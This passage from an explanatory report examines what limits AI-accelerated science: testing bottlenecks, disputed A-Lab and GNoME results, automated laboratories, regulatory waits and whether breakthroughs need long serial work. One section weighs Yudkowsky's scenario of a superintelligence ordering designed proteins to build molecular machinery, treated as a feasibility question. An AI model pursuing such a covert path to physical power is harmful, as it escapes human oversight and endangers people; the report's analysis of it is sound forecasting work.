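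A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, seemed to show that machines could also test predictions. Its team reported that robots had tried to make 58 predicted compounds in 17 days and succeeded with 41. A-Lab took its targets mainly from the Materials Project database and used Google DeepMind's data to check their stability. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. In a disordered crystal, different elements share the same positions at random. The prediction method gives each element its own place, so it can list a known material as new.

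In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reported similar problems in GNoME's own list. They found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use. The calculations may still be useful as training data for learned potentials, even if no one makes the crystals.

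Google DeepMind picked out some candidates by likely use, including 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough for better batteries. Such shortlists matter because attempting all 381,000 crystals at the pace A-Lab reported would take about 300 years, and that would only establish which ones chemists can make. Researchers would still have to measure whether each of those conducts ions, survives repeated charging or does whatever else the application needs.

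## Finding what must still be tested or waited for

Chemists still have to make and measure the 381,000 materials on Google DeepMind's list of stable crystals, while a computer can sometimes check a mathematical proof the day a mathematician receives it. Much of the time that AI can't save is spent checking answers, and the time this takes varies by field. A forecaster can estimate how long checking will take in an unfamiliar field by asking how people there find out whether an answer is right.

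### Questions to ask about any field

1. Do scientists know the laws that govern the problem?
2. Can a computer solve those laws accurately in a reasonable time?
3. If not, do measurements exist that a model could learn from instead?
4. How much does it cost to test one answer, and how long does it take?
5. How many rounds of testing does the work need, and can they run at once?

If scientists know the relevant laws and a computer can solve the equations, calculation can replace much of the testing. If the equations take too long to solve, a model trained on earlier measurements may be able to predict the result, as AlphaFold does for protein structures. Otherwise, researchers have to run the experiment. The minimum time is then the length of one round of experiments multiplied by the number of rounds that must be done in sequence.

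| Problem | Laws known? | Quick to compute? | Data to learn from? | Time for one test | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem | Yes | Checking a proof is; finding one may not be | Plenty of published proofs | Usually minutes or hours, once in a form a computer can check | Many, mostly at once |
| The structure of a natural protein | Yes | No | Yes, about fifty years of measurements | Months or years by experiment | Often one |
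| A battery material | Yes | Partly | Patchy | Days to make a sample, months to wear it out | Several in sequence, with many samples in each |
| A drug for ageing | Only the chemistry | No | Little on what extends human life | Years | Several in sequence |
| A new fundamental particle | No | Only what existing theories predict | Too little to choose between theories | Years, at one or two facilities | Few, but each may need a new machine |

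The theorem is the easiest to test. Once someone has written a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, checking it takes very little computing. People still have to confirm that the theorem's statement in Lean means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. But finding the proof can take a lot of computing. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give the Navier–Stokes solution as an example and conclude that even mathematicians have to consider how much computing an answer is worth.

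Chemists can calculate how easily ions move through a perfect crystal, but batteries often fail where two materials meet, or after hundreds of charges. A test of 1,000 cycles, with an hour to charge and an hour to discharge, takes 83 days. A laboratory can test many cells at once, but it can't test an improved version based on how they fail until it has seen them fail. Tomašev and colleagues add that some candidate materials may be explosive or highly toxic, which limits how freely an AI system could try them.

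Biologists know the chemistry of an anti-ageing drug but have no equations for how a body ages. A mouse lives for two or three years, so even an animal test of lifespan is slow, and a drug that works in mice may do nothing for people.

Particle physicists can have the right idea decades before they can test it. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the mechanism that gives other particles mass, in 1964. Experimenters found it in 2012, after building the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Thinking faster in 1964 would have saved little of those 48 years unless it had also produced a cheaper way to detect the particle.

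The answers in the table can change. Tomašev and colleagues note that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the cost of developing a drug has risen. They expect AI to speed up science very unevenly, with faster progress in fields where computers can check results.

### The protein-folding forecast

Some people think a sufficiently intelligent AI could skip most of the tests in the table. The best-known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagined a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that works out how proteins fold. It orders proteins of its own design from commercial laboratories and uses them to build microscopic machinery. He thought this might take about a week once the AI could solve folding.

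Yudkowsky has since said that he thought folding was the least likely step. He had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict how specially chosen proteins fold, which would be easier than predicting natural ones. Critics doubted even that, and many argued that protein folding is NP-hard.

In the 1990s, computer scientists proved that a simplified version of protein folding is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case of it would also give a fast method for every problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. In the simplified version, the protein is a chain on a grid, each link either repels water or doesn't, and the task is to find the fold that brings the most water-repelling links together.

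The objection seemed strong because a protein could fold in so many ways. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. Trying them all, at a rate of one every trillionth of a second, would take more than 10²⁸ years. Yet many real proteins fold in milliseconds, so they don't try every shape.

The proof of hardness concerns the worst cases, and natural proteins are not among them. Most random chains of amino acids never settle into a stable shape. Evolution kept the rare ones that fold quickly and reliably, because an organism can't use a protein that doesn't. A method can therefore work well on natural proteins and still fail on most of the chains covered by the proof.

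A protein that can't easily reach its lowest-energy shape gets stuck in another one, and cells have machinery that helps proteins fold and destroys many of those that fold wrongly. So a program only has to predict the shape a protein ends up in, which doesn't require solving the hard version of the problem. The proof is also about methods that are always right, and a program can be useful while making some mistakes, as AlphaFold is.

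The critics were therefore wrong to treat NP-hardness as decisive. But evolution's success doesn't prove that folding is easy to predict, because evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms in which to find good sequences. A forecaster also needs to know what information a program started with.

AlphaFold 2 had a great deal of existing data to learn from, including roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank. Measuring those structures again would cost about $17 billion, at $100,000 each. AlphaFold 2 also used the sequences of related proteins, which are in effect the results of a very long experiment, since each one comes from an organism that survived.

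Testing the predictions was easy too. In CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994, teams predict protein structures that biologists are about to finish measuring. The teams get a reliable score within months, without paying for any experiments. Researchers had claimed in the 1990s to have largely solved the problem, and these blind tests showed that they were still far from solving it.

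Yudkowsky was right that AI could solve protein folding, and even too cautious, since a system far below superintelligence did it for natural proteins in general. But AlphaFold relied on fifty years of experiments, finding a pattern in their results that people had missed. The forecast's success is therefore a good reason to look for other fields where the data have already been collected, but a weaker reason to expect AI to do without data.

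Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls the hardest obstacles of this kind "root node" bottlenecks, meaning problems whose solution allows progress on many others. Kohli, who works at Google DeepMind, gives protein folding and the search for stable materials as examples. The two differ in the data available for training and testing. Google DeepMind had measurements for AlphaFold, its protein-folding model, but mainly approximate calculations for GNoME, its materials model.

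### Building a nanomachine at the first attempt

The next step in Yudkowsky's scenario is much more controversial. In the 1980s the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could design them with few or no preliminary experiments.

Critics reply that thinking cannot reveal a fact that the available data don't contain. For example, ten thousand brilliant engineers with a billion years to think could not work out how many fingers a stranger is holding up behind his back. Yudkowsky accepts that such a limit exists but argues that people are nowhere near it. In his view, even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in the observations he had.

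Information theory makes the disagreement more precise. If the remaining possibilities are equally likely, a yes-or-no observation can be guaranteed to rule out at most half of them. Finding the right one among a billion therefore takes about 30 observations. Someone who rules out only a quarter each time needs about 72. Better reasoning would more than halve the number in this example, but it couldn't reduce it to zero. But one photograph contains millions of bits, so the minimum number of experiments may be very small if each one measures a lot.

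The critics' other main argument is that errors in a model compound. Suppose a design depends on 1,000 separate predictions, each with a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. If each prediction were 99.99% reliable, the chance would be about 90%. A first attempt could therefore succeed, but only if predictions were much more reliable than they are now. Critics doubt that simulation alone can make them that reliable, because approximate methods for molecules still produce errors.

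An attempt to build diamond structures atom by atom ran into both kinds of difficulty. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the project, which began in the early 2000s and was mostly theoretical. They designed a fine tip that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then pull away. In one set of simulations, a tip containing germanium failed four times out of five because it took the carbon atoms with it. In a later, more detailed simulation, the same tip succeeded every time.

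The project's only experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Diamond's surface is so hard to image that the team could not have seen whether a tip had placed any atoms. They switched to silicon and used a tip to move surface atoms between two positions, which was an achievement but still far from a machine that assembles things.

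Yudkowsky replies that the critics' reasoning would also have led them to dismiss protein folding. In 2008 people could cite countless weak forces, unstable intermediate shapes and decades of failure as reasons it couldn't be solved, and they were wrong. His argument is a fair warning against treating a long record of human failure as proof that a problem is unsolvable. But it doesn't show that nanomachines are a similar case, because they have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank's measured structures. A model trained only on approximate simulations would have no measurements to correct its errors.

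His supporters have a stronger argument, which is that a designer can choose parts that are easy to predict, such as stiff ones with wide safety margins, and avoid the rest. Electronics engineers often build complicated circuit boards that work the first time without simulating every electron. They simulate the basic components in detail and then treat each one as a simple unit. Critics answer that circuit board components work as expected because manufacturers have measured them thoroughly, and that nobody has done this for the parts of a nanomachine.

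Testing parts separately greatly reduces the problem of compounding errors, though both sides sometimes argue as though the only choices were one attempt or decades of laboratory work. About 11% of the protein binders designed with GPT-6.2 attached to their targets. If a device needed ten such parts and each had an 11% chance of working, a device assembled from untested parts would work about once in four billion attempts. But a laboratory could test a hundred versions of each part in parallel, then assemble the ones that worked. That would take two rounds of experiments, or more if the parts interfered with one another.

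The folding case showed that complexity theory and past failure are poor guides to what AI can predict. The diamond project showed that simulations can disagree about a basic step, and that an experiment can fail for reasons missing from the model. Neither side has shown how many rounds of experiments the best possible designer would need. In a field with few measurements, a forecaster should expect several rounds and give a small probability to needing only one. Data on how often complicated AI designs work the first time in the laboratory are most likely to change this estimate.

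### The validation bottleneck

In July 2026 Google DeepMind called the more everyday version of this problem the "validation bottleneck". AI agents can now produce many plausible hypotheses for little money, but testing each one takes almost as long as before. For example, an agent can suggest a gene that might reverse ageing in cells, but it can't find out by itself whether changing that gene works. Scientists already have trouble getting enough time at shared facilities, and Google DeepMind expects the extra hypotheses to lengthen the queues.

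Whether an answer from Google DeepMind's program AlphaEvolve still needs an experiment depends on how the answer is scored. A user writes the problem as computer code and supplies a way to score answers. AlphaEvolve then generates many candidate programs, keeps those with the highest scores and creates new versions of them, all without supervision. It has helped to design Google's computer chips and to solve open problems in mathematics. If the user is looking for a catalyst, the score comes from a calculation, so a chemist still has to make the highest-scoring candidate and measure its performance.

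Mathematics has a smaller version of the problem. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on an AI system for proofs, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. A computer can confirm that a long proof is correct, but mathematicians still need time to understand it before they can build on it.

Google DeepMind makes systems that generate hypotheses, so it has an interest in describing good ideas as plentiful. The growing backlogs reported in the survey of 637 researchers support its view that tests are scarce, but they do not show that the ideas waiting to be tested are good.

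Researchers can avoid some tests by using old data. Hospital records, for instance, may show that patients who take a certain drug live longer. Tomašev and colleagues explain that this correlation is rarely enough, because the drug may simply go to healthier patients. Old data are useful for discarding bad ideas, but they describe past conditions, so they can't reliably predict the effect of something new without further assumptions.

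A search by AI tends to find the places where a simulation is wrong. Suppose one design in 10,000 works, and a simulation passes every working design along with one in 1,000 of the others. If an agent searches a million designs, the simulation will pass about 100 that work and 1,000 that don't. Only about 9% of the shortlist works, even though the simulation is wrong about only 0.1% of designs. But the laboratory now has about 1,100 designs to test instead of a million, which is why Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to filter designs, not to replace experiments.

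They also recommend testing in stages, with a calculation first, then a small experiment, then a full-scale one. This saves money because most bad ideas fail early, but it can delay good ones. If a two-month pilot comes before a twelve-month experiment, a successful idea takes fourteen months, so a team in a hurry with plenty of money might run both at once.

### What automated laboratories can do

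Robots can make tests cheaper and more frequent. At A-Lab, robots mix powders, bake them, and examine the products with X-rays, and an AI agent uses the results to propose the next experiments. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

Even if an automated laboratory does 100 times as much work as a researcher, a forecaster shouldn't divide the length of a project by 100. Running all week gives the laboratory 168 hours to a person's 40, a factor of about four. The rest of the gain has to come from handling samples faster and processing many at once. Suppose each sample needs eight hours in a furnace, and a researcher completes one round every working day. If a robot needs only an hour for everything else, it can complete about 19 rounds a week instead of five. When each experiment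 depends on the last, the robot is less than four times as fast, however many samples it puts in the furnace.

Breakdowns reduce the gain further. A rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, and the robots can't always restart by themselves. Sisson describes a graduate student getting a message in the middle of the night, checking the laboratory's cameras and trying to fix the fault from bed. Long procedures are especially vulnerable. If each of a run's 20 steps works 99.5% of the time, about one run in ten will stop.

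Interpreting the results is another weak point. People took much longer to identify A-Lab's disputed compounds than the robots had taken to make them, and *Nature* later corrected the paper.

Many experiments are also unsuitable for robots. Ashu Singhal, a founder of the laboratory-software company Benchling, told R&D World that roughly a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house, a third are better sent to an outside contractor, and a third are one-off tests that may never repay the cost of automating them. If each group also took up a third of a project's time, making the repetitive experiments 100 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.5 times faster. Singhal sells both automation and software for laboratories that employ people, so he has reasons to exaggerate in either direction.

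R&D World also cites a survey by the Pistoia Alliance, a life sciences non-profit, in which only 1% of respondents said AI was valuable in the "wet lab", where people work with chemicals and living material. More than half saw benefits in preparing reports and applications for regulators. But the gains can be large where the work is uniform. The drug company Merck reports that automating the analysis of patient samples from vaccine trials improved efficiency tenfold. The system has handled more than 1.1 million samples.

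Such laboratories are expensive to build because of the robots and computing they rely on, according to Google DeepMind. It reports that the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. Britain has an £81 million centre for materials research. Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more shared facilities and to rent out time in existing ones, so that outside researchers can test predictions. It has set up its own laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London.

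### Physical waits and waits that people could change

A forecaster should record the reason for each wait as well as its length, because a new rule or a larger budget could eliminate some waits, while others would remain under any reform. The table gives common examples.

| Wait | What sets its length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Cells growing or chemicals reacting | Biology and chemistry | A different test |
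| A crop's growing season | Biology and weather | Trials in both hemispheres, for two seasons a year |
| Time at a large facility | The number of facilities | Money, followed by years of construction |
| Finding trial volunteers | How many eligible people agree to take part | More hospitals, better searches of medical records |
| Following patients | The speed of the disease and the evidence regulators want | Larger trials, or earlier signs that regulators accept |
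| Ethical and regulatory review | Rules and the number of reviewers | More staff or different rules |
| Access to private data | Privacy law and commercial secrecy | Secure analysis on the owner's computers |

How long a trial must follow patients depends partly on biology and partly on how many people researchers choose to enrol. Suppose a drug for ageing cuts deaths by 20% among people who would otherwise have a 2% chance of dying each year. Researchers would need to record about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the effect. That would take about three and a half years with 10,000 volunteers, but less than one year with 40,000. Enrolling more people saves this much time only if the drug acts at once. If it slows damage that takes a decade to become fatal, more volunteers won't help much, and researchers will need an earlier sign of ageing that reliably predicts who will live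 longer. Proving that a sign is reliable would also take years of follow-up.

AI could even make some waits longer. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if AI produces treatments for ever more specific groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from. Better matching of patients to trials may not fully make up for this, because many people live far from a research centre, can't afford to take part or don't trust the researchers.

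Secrecy also wastes time. Companies keep many failed experiments to themselves, so an AI system that has access only to published results may propose an experiment that has already failed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a market that pays companies for such data, and a system that lets an outside AI query a hospital's computers without seeing patients' records. Google DeepMind thinks this kind of secure access could cut a doctoral student's data analysis from years to days.

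Many rules that slow research exist for good reasons. Doctors may assign patients to treatments at random only while experts are unsure which is better, so a medical trial can't work like a website that constantly tries new versions on its visitors. Researchers who want to alter the climate have only one planet to test on, and a mistake might be irreversible. Forecasters should therefore not assume that governments will remove every delay they legally could.

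It helps to calculate the earliest finish date twice, once with today's rules and queues and once with only the physical waits. If a project needs ten months of cell growth and eight months of approvals and queues, all in sequence, it would take 18 months under present conditions and ten after complete reform, even if thought and labour were instant. Estimating how much of those eight months will be removed requires a forecast about institutions, which a more capable AI model may not change.

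## Testing the claim that breakthroughs need long, unbroken human work

Some research involves no cell cultures, patients or particle accelerators, yet still takes people years. A common explanation is that breakthroughs grow out of long, unbroken human thought, which nobody can hurry. That belief combines three claims, and each calls for different evidence:

- a breakthrough needs a large total amount of work;
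- it has great serial depth, so many steps have to follow one another;
- it needs continuity, with one mind staying on the problem throughout.

A ten-year project can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Suppose a botanist needs ten generations to improve a plant that produces one generation a year. Choosing which plants to breed takes a week each year. The project has great serial depth, because each generation has to grow before the botanist can breed the next. But the total work is only ten weeks, and a new botanist with good notes could take over every spring. The table compares this project with two others that would take one person ten years.

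| Project | Total work | With ten people at once | With a new person every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding a plant through ten yearly generations | 10 weeks | Still 10 years | 10 years |
| Identifying 25,000 museum beetles, ten a day | 10 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| Finding the only two letters in the same handwriting among 25,000, reading ten a day | 10 years | 1 year, but they miss the pair nine times in ten | 10 years, but they miss the pair nine times in ten |

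The letters can be read in any order, so few steps in the search have to wait for earlier ones, but the search depends on one reader remembering all the letters. If ten readers had a precise way to describe handwriting, they could compare notes instead of relying on one person's memory. Whether research needs one person's continuous work often depends on how hard it is to pass on what that person knows.

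Handovers can slow research a lot. Suppose a theory takes ten years of one person's thought, and each successor needs a year to catch up. If the person changes every two years, the first contributes two years of progress and each later one contributes only one, so the theory takes 18 years. If the person changes every year, nobody gets beyond the first year's progress. But if catching up took only a week, handovers would add little time.

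AI would help with each of these conditions differently. More copies of a model can divide a large amount of work among themselves. A model that thinks faster finishes a long chain of reasoning sooner, but it still has to wait out a growing season. The need for continuity slows AI only if the model loses track of a long problem or hands it over badly.

### Wiles, Perelman and Zhang

The best-known evidence that breakthroughs need long, unbroken work comes from mathematicians who worked alone for years. In 1986, Andrew Wiles started working on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. He told almost nobody and announced a proof in 1993. Reviewers found a gap, which he closed in September 1994 with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

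Wiles's repair of the gap is unusually good evidence that continuity can matter. In 1991 he gave up on an approach based on Iwasawa theory, a branch of number theory, and switched to a method that Matthias Flach had just developed. The gap was in his use of that method, and when he worked out why it failed, he saw that the reason gave him what the Iwasawa approach had lacked. A mathematician who joined in 1993 would have learned about Flach's method from the manuscript, but probably not where Wiles had got stuck two years earlier.

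But Wiles also had to wait for other people's work. He began in 1986 because Ken Ribet had just proved that Fermat's theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. Someone who thought ten times faster would still have had to invent Flach's method or wait about five years for it.

Grigori Perelman spent about seven years, mostly alone in St Petersburg, on the Poincaré conjecture, a statement from 1904 about which three-dimensional shapes are equivalent to a sphere. His proof, posted in 2002 and 2003, completed a programme that Richard Hamilton had started in 1982, using an equation that gradually smooths out a shape. Hamilton had got stuck where the shape pinches off into pieces. Perelman learned what he needed to continue the work mainly from Hamilton's papers and lectures. The programme took about twenty years in all, which is good evidence that some breakthroughs need a long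 sequence of steps that build on each other, but it also shows that one person doesn't have to do them all.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. He had worked on the problem for about three years when the decisive idea came to him while visiting a friend in July 2012. He too started from other people's work, a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had published a few years earlier.

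These three stories have a serious selection problem, because hardly anyone records the long solitary efforts that fail. One exception is Christos Papakyriakopoulos, a Greek mathematician who lived and worked largely alone in Princeton. He spent much of his later career on the Poincaré conjecture and died in 1976 without a proof. Suppose 300 mathematicians each spend seven years alone on a famous problem, and we hear only about the three who succeed. To find out whether working alone helped, we would need to know what fraction of those who worked in other ways succeeded. If 30 out of 3,000 did, the success rate would be 1% for both groups, and working alone would have made no difference.

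### Polymath8 and simultaneous discovery

Zhang's result also led to a clear example of fast shared research. In June 2013 the mathematician Terence Tao started Polymath8, an open project whose participants posted partial results on a blog and a wiki. By the end of July they had cut Zhang's bound of 70 million to 4,680, and by April 2014 it was 246.

The work was easy to share because Zhang's argument had three parts, each producing a number that the next part used. Some participants improved an estimate of how evenly primes are spread. Others found better ways to calculate from that estimate how many numbers a pattern needs to guarantee that it contains two primes infinitely often. A third group used computers to find the narrowest pattern with that many numbers. Participants could improve one part without mastering the others, and the whole group could see at once whether the bound had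 fallen.

The next big idea came from outside Polymath8. In November 2013 James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate, brought the bound down to 600 with a different and simpler method, which the project then used to reach 246. Both times, one person working alone found the method and shared work then improved the result. This suggests that new approaches are harder to divide among people than improvements are, though it is only one case.

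Collaborations have their own selection problem. An earlier Polymath project, on a question Paul Erdős had asked about sequences of +1s and −1s, stalled in 2010 after proving some partial results. Tao solved the problem in 2015, after a commenter on his blog suggested a connection to his other work. The open collaboration had not solved the problem on schedule, but its written record saved Tao some of the effort because he could use one of its partial results five years later.

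Tao had independently found the essential idea of Maynard's method at about the same time. Such coincidences are common. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. If several people reach an idea within a few years, after centuries in which nobody did, the timing probably depended more on what the field already knew than on any one person's long effort.

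Independent discoveries of the same idea are strong evidence that a particular person is rarely essential. They are weaker evidence against the need for unbroken work, because each discoverer may have needed years of unbroken thought. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change in 1837, had the main idea about 15 months later, and spent much of the next 20 years gathering evidence and working on other things. Wallace wrote up the idea within a few days of thinking of it in 1858, but he had been wondering where species came from since about 1845. Neither Darwin's 20 years nor Wallace's 13 is a good estimate of how long the idea itself took.

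### Funding scientists for longer

If long, undisturbed work leads to breakthroughs, scientists with longer and freer funding should make more of them. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tested this in the life sciences by studying scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder that gives researchers wide freedom and tolerates early failure. Grants from the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) at that time usually lasted three to five years, had more specific aims and stopped at once unless the agency renewed them.

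Through 2006, the economists tracked the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI first funded between 1993 and 1995. MIT News describes two comparison groups of accomplished NIH-funded scientists: 393 winners of early-career prizes, and 92 holders of an NIH award for highly promising projects. After adjusting for earlier differences, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% relative to the prize winners, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than their own least-cited earlier work, which suggests they were taking more risks.

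The 96% figure is probably too high. Nintil, a blog that examines research on science, points out that before the award the HHMI scientists already had about 2.3 times as many top-1% papers each as the prize winners. HHMI also interviewed its candidates, so it could pick people for qualities that don't appear in publication records. The economists' statistical model of who got selected explained only 16% of the variation. A simpler method compares the change in one group with the change in the other. It is less vulnerable to earlier trends, and it gives an effect on top papers of 43%.

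Even an effect of 96% would mean only that elite scientists produce about twice as many highly cited papers with long funding, not that breakthroughs need it. One prize winner in the comparison group had 38 top-1% papers without it. HHMI's support also combined more time with more freedom and prestige, so the study can't separate their effects. The head of a biology laboratory keeps the research going in a consistent direction, but students and junior researchers who leave after a few years do most of the experiments.

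An evaluation of NIH's Pioneer Award gives a rough idea of whether longer funding helps. Like HHMI, the award funds broad research plans, but only for five years. HHMI renews more than 80% of its scientists, which Nintil says leads to a median of about 16 years of support. In the evaluation, 94 experts rated 1,923 leading papers by 35 Pioneers, HHMI scientists and several comparison groups. They rated the Pioneers' papers well above those of similar scientists on ordinary NIH grants and only slightly below those of the HHMI scientists. If long funding were essential, we would expect a larger gap between the Pioneers and the HHMI scientists. This evidence is suggestive at best, because NIH didn't choose the Pioneers at random either.

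The evaluation also found that, for the same money, NIH could have funded ordinary grants that produced about twice as many papers. According to an earlier report on the award, 80% of unsuccessful applicants had pursued at least part of their proposed research without it.

*Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked researchers about hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths, which avoids the problem of talented people getting the best grants. On average, longer grants made no clear difference to the risks researchers said they would take, but made them put less emphasis on speed. Making a grant about 2.7 times as long raised tenured professors' willingness to take risks by roughly 10 percentage points more than that of professors without tenure, who may face a performance review before a long grant could produce results. These are stated intentions rather than discoveries, but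 they suggest that longer grants encourage risk only when researchers also have job security.

### Soares's case for serial time

In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that some theoretical research takes years of sequential work, no matter how many people work on it. He was writing about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

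Soares illustrated the argument with an imaginary problem that needs 1,000 person-years of work. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces, at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that nobody can shorten. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, but 4,000 people would also need 25 years. If the deadline is 26 years away, an action that brings it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish, even if that action also completes all 900 person-years of the shorter pieces.

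He gave two reasons why theory might work like this. A researcher may have to withdraw for several years to rebuild the basic concepts, as he thought Albert Einstein did for general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck for algebraic geometry. Fields also seem to advance through concepts that are slightly wrong. One generation develops them, and the next learns them young enough to see their flaws and replace them. If a field needs three such rounds, money and talent can't fit them into five years.

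Soares has also written that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". Someone with a personal vision of how to solve a problem rarely speeds up work on another person's vision, so two such people usually make two separate attempts. This raises the chance that one attempt succeeds but doesn't make success come much sooner.

His two historical examples, Einstein and Grothendieck, worked less alone than it sounds. Einstein took eight years, but he needed his friend Marcel Grossmann to show him the right mathematics in 1912. David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and was working on the same final equations by November, though historians still argue about how close he came. Grothendieck did much of his rebuilding in a regular seminar, with colleagues who wrote up large parts of it. Einstein and Grothendieck each had a vision that others lacked, but other people could contribute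 once they had explained it.

Critics replied that Soares had drawn his examples from theory, where work may be unusually serial. Engineers often work much faster in wartime, when governments put more people on a problem. A supporter answered that this contrast supported Soares, because engineers can divide the work only after someone has worked out what kind of solution to build, and alignment had not reached that stage.

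Another objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which work is serial. A problem may look indivisible only because nobody has found a way to divide it, and researchers working in parallel might find one. Soares also assumes the 25-year pieces in his example, so it shows what would follow if a field needed long serial work, but it isn't evidence that alignment or any other field does.

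Others suggested ways to save serial time, such as giving a theorist expert tutors and assistants, or bringing together people whose ideas combine well. One commenter with experience of academia guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would make each other more productive on a new problem. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, which would probably include no such pair, while a hundred form 4,950, which would include about 5 to 25. If the guess is anywhere near right, researchers in a field could seem to gain little from working together mainly because the field is small.

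### Faster thought and more thought

The speed of AI affects research differently from the number of copies. In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky explained the difference in terms of serial depth, or how many steps have to happen one after another. He gave the examples that engineers couldn't invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and that Intel didn't bring out chips twice as fast by hiring twice as many researchers.

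Suppose a proof takes 30 years of thought, and every step depends on the last. Thirty copies of a mathematician would still need 30 years, but a single mathematician who thought 30 times faster would need one year. At that speed, Wiles's eight years would shrink to about 14 weeks, provided that he spent all of it thinking and could have done without the results he was waiting for. So even if breakthroughs need long, unbroken thought, that is not by itself a reason to expect AI to take years over them, if it thinks fast enough and can keep track of its reasoning throughout.

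Yudkowsky also suggests a quick test of whether faster thought would help a field, which is to check whether its equipment sits idle. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their main instruments, so astronomers who thought faster would mostly be left waiting for telescope time. Most other laboratories stop work overnight so that people can sleep, which suggests that they are waiting for researchers more than for equipment. The test is useful but crude, because a biology laboratory may close overnight while its cultures keep growing at a rate that faster thought can't change.

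His evidence on the number of thinkers is weaker. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. They played far better than their best member could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's discussion forum, which makes the result much less informative. New team members would also tend to study moves that others had already studied, whereas a chess program can easily give each processor different ones.

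Yudkowsky's broader impression was that science did not advance much faster from 1970 to 2010 than in the 40 years before, despite having far more scientists. He considered whether problems had become harder or discoveries had to build on one another, but he thought the main cause was the way people organise science, including slow communication, years of training for each newcomer and poor funding decisions. If so, AI copies could share work much better than people do. But if the main cause is that discoveries have to build on one another, AI copies would meet the same limit.

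Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies a version of the question. The researchers imagined every employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thought in total. The company's computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate. The table converts their answers into speed-ups.

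| Researcher | One of their own past projects | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the next 3 years' worth of progress, 3 times for 30 years' worth |
| 2 | 2–10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 8–11 times, perhaps much more | 20 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, about 3 times for 10 years' worth |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5–10 times for 10 years' worth |

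Forethought summarises the range as a 2- to 20-fold speed-up, a small fraction of the 900-fold increase in thought. Most of the researchers named the time and computing power needed to run experiments as the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if thinking became instant and nothing else changed, a 2-fold speed-up would mean that experiments and other waits had taken up half of the original time, and a 20-fold speed-up would mean that they had taken up 5%.

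Much of the disagreement was about how much experimental work better thinking could save. Researcher 3 thought better priorities could make a whole project 10 to 100 times faster, while researcher 5 estimated a gain of 5%. Small experiments are quick, but some methods work only in large models, so a small test can be misleading. One researcher also doubted that companies could use so many workers, because it might be "really hard to divide up the work between them".

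Five people from the interviewers' own networks are too few for a forecast, and they answered in March 2024, when AI did far less research than it does now. The scenario also increased speed and numbers together, so their answers don't show how much either would achieve alone. But they suggest that research can still require a long sequence of steps, even with enormously more thinking, when each round of thinking has to wait for an experiment. Pure mathematics mostly doesn't involve that wait, so AI's recent proofs test more directly how much the time needed for thinking can be shortened.

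### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

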